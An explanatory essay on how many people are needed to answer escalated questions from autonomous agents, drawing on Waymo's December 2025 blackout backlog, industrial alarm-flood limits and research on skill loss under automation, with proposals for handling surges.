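On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits at the intersection for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that its cars had no notable problems with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars sat at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

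Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the category regulators use for cars that can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic. At a hearing on January 9, the company claimed the figures were confidential, but it released them three weeks later. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), have reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area.

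The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, so the people who knew which cars were blocking an ambulance also had to wait in a queue. The city warns that it didn't design its records to measure this, and that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars and the blackout.

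According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Each request may have been reasonable on its own. The usual threshold for asking includes the burden of one question on the person and on the system that asks it, but not the delay for the requests waiting behind it. That delay is close to nothing on a quiet day and large in a blackout.

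Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how many staff were on duty. If all 829 cars had sent a request at once and each took a minute to answer, 70 people would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all, assuming no other city needed them. But a car that gets past one dark signal soon reaches another, where it may send another request. A stopped car also holds up the cars behind it, including other Waymo cars, which may then need help too.

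In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that pictures of the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. Staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Before Waymo gave its explanation, he also speculated that companies in the industry rank and assign requests poorly when there are too many, which could make delays grow much faster than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo later confirmed the backlog but didn't say how it ordered its queue.

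Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. The timing supports him, since signals had been failing since noon and Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after the requests surged. But the software's confirmation rule produced the requests, so the two causes are hard to separate. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

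Waymo changed its software so that it can mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there then send fewer questions about dark signals because the software can attribute them to the outage. A sudden rise in these questions now also sets off an internal alert. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents. They also said they had created a kind of triage system, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when capacity would increase. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

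The change should help in the next blackout, but it applies only to dark traffic lights. An earthquake would raise other questions, such as whether a cracked bridge is safe to cross. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle as the company expands to 15 US cities.

### Alarm rates in industrial plants

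Operators of refineries and chemical plants have dealt with too many alarms for decades, and their industry has developed limits on how many one person should receive. Each alarm is supposed to require a response, like a question from an agent, so these limits are a reasonable starting point for limiting questions from agents.

Emerson, which sells control systems, gives typical targets of one or two alarms per operator every ten minutes and fewer than 288 a day. It recommends action when the rate exceeds three every ten minutes or 432 a day. Process Engineering's *Less equals more plant safety and efficiency* cites a stricter guideline of six an hour. IChemE reproduces a definition from industry standards in which an "alarm flood" begins when alarms come faster than the operator can manage them, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

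Applied to agents that each ask once every four hours, these limits give much lower numbers than the fan-out formula:

| Method | Agents per person |
|---|---|
| Fan-out formula | 81 |
| Four people for 200 agents | 50 |
| At most 12 questions an hour | 48 |
| At most six questions an hour | 24 |

The strictest limit would require nine people for the 200 agents. That is probably more than necessary if answering questions is their whole job, because the limit is meant for plant operators, who also have a plant to run. For an accounts clerk with other work to do, answering six questions an hour takes 18 minutes, plus the time needed to get back to the other work.

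People may not pay attention even when the average alarm rate is acceptable. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, according to HPOG, which publishes safety guidance for the oil and gas industry. They received 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 during one incident, at about 12 a minute. Even if one operator had received all the alarms on an ordinary day, the rate would have been below the level at which Emerson recommends action. If most alarms don't matter, people learn to ignore them almost regardless of how often they arrive, much as developers do with permission prompts.

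According to EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, plant engineers add an alarm for each new way that something could fail, until a bad day sets off so many that the alarms themselves become a cause of failure. Waymo's confirmation checks seem to have caused a similar problem, because they made sense for each car but overwhelmed the people supporting the fleet. A company that adds a trigger should therefore estimate how many questions it would produce on the worst day as well as on an average one.

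### Harder questions and less practice

Agents that ask fewer questions can still need as many staff. Suppose the 200 agents learn to handle the easier half of their questions. They now ask 25 an hour, but these harder questions take six minutes each. That is still enough work for 2.5 people, and with three people on duty the average wait doubles to more than eight minutes.

Escalated questions become even harder to answer when people lose practice at routine work. Lisanne Bainbridge warned about this in her 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough and leave the difficult ones to people. Without routine work, people lose physical skills and find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. They also can't refine that knowledge without seeing the results of their own decisions.

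Bainbridge noted that a company may not notice this at first, because the first people to supervise an automated process used to run it by hand, while their successors never did. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. A finance department might see the problem several years after it introduces an agent, when the clerks who remember both Hansens have retired.

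The best-known recent evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

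The difference is statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something. That habit would also matter for anyone who supervises an agent, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

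The doctors also kept performing every examination themselves, with or without the AI. Escalation removes most routine cases from people's work, so it could weaken their skills more. However, people still practise on hard cases, which they may not do when an AI assists with every case. No study here compares escalation with constant assistance.

When one large team serves many systems, each person gets even less practice with rare problems. If a rare problem comes up ten times a month, a single clerk sees all ten cases, while each member of a team of 50 sees one about every five months. Routing all cases of that kind to three specialists would keep them in practice, but cases would wait longer when all three are busy.

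### Preparing for a surge

The quickest way to handle 200 questions with one cause is to answer them once. If the bank has changed its payment form, answering each agent separately takes ten hours of staff time, while sending one answer to all of them takes three minutes. Waymo's blackout marking works this way, since one piece of information serves every car in the region.

The system first has to detect that the questions are related. At 50 questions an hour, about eight arrive every ten minutes. If they were independent, 20 or more would arrive in only about one in 2,400 ten-minute periods, so a twentieth question within ten minutes is a good reason to look for a common cause. Comparing the questions by place, supplier or type would often reveal it.

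A mistake in a shared answer also affects every system that uses it. If people answer 2% of questions wrongly, 200 separate answers will contain about four mistakes, while one answer shared by 200 systems has a 2% chance of being wrong for all of them. An independent check by a second person adds only a few minutes and is easily worth it here. The answer should also apply only to systems in the same situation, so that a car on a street where the power is back doesn't treat a working red light as part of the blackout.

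Reserve staff are useful when the questions differ from one another. With 16 reserves, the team of four grows to 20 and can answer 200 questions in half an hour instead of two and a half hours. Answering them all within five minutes would take 120 people, which few companies would pay for. Reserves who normally do other work cost less but are out of practice, and a disaster may affect them too. Cummings's proposal for backup remote operations should therefore require backup staff to train regularly and some of them to work outside the affected region.

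Ranking the questions by urgency can prevent much of the harm, although it adds no capacity. If ten of the 200 are urgent, four people can finish those in under eight minutes by taking them first. In random order, the urgent ones would wait over an hour on average. The system often can't identify which questions are urgent, because a stopped car may have no data showing that an ambulance is on its way. People who know of an emergency need a separate line with its own staff. KQED reports that a California law was due to require such a line from July 2026, on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

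A company can also let its agents do less when the queue grows. Once 20 questions are waiting, for example, the agents could finish their current routine work and start nothing that is likely to need a person. If this stopped all new questions, the four people would clear the backlog in two and a half hours instead of nearly four. Waymo took an extreme version of this step when it suspended its service, but it did so late. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because the cars already on the street still had to leave it. A limit triggered automatically by the length of the queue would take effect sooner than one that depends on a manager recognising the problem.

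When people are too busy to answer quickly, letting agents decide more by themselves is sensible only for small mistakes that are easy to fix. If a long wait raises the cost of a question from $5 to $25, an agent facing a $500 mistake should, by the threshold for asking, ask only when its chance of error exceeds 7%, up from 3%. For serious mistakes, this means that the company accepts more risk because it has too few people, at a time when conditions are unusual and the agent's estimate of its own error rate is least reliable. In those cases, agents that can wait safely should wait for an answer.

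Practice cases address the loss of skill, and a well-staffed team has time for them. The four people in the example are free for about 22 minutes of every hour. They could spend some of that time on old cases with known answers, putting them aside when a real question arrives. If the practice cases resemble the ones that agents escalate, the company can also use the results to estimate its staff's error rate, which it needs for the threshold.

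Nobody can write practice cases for events they haven't imagined, as Bainbridge observed about simulator training. But people can rehearse the general response to a surge, including who declares it, who calls in the reserves and who has authority to stop the agents. San Francisco has asked regulators to make driverless car companies test their emergency plans with city agencies, in discussion exercises and, where the agencies request it, on the road. It wants the requirements to grow with the fleet.
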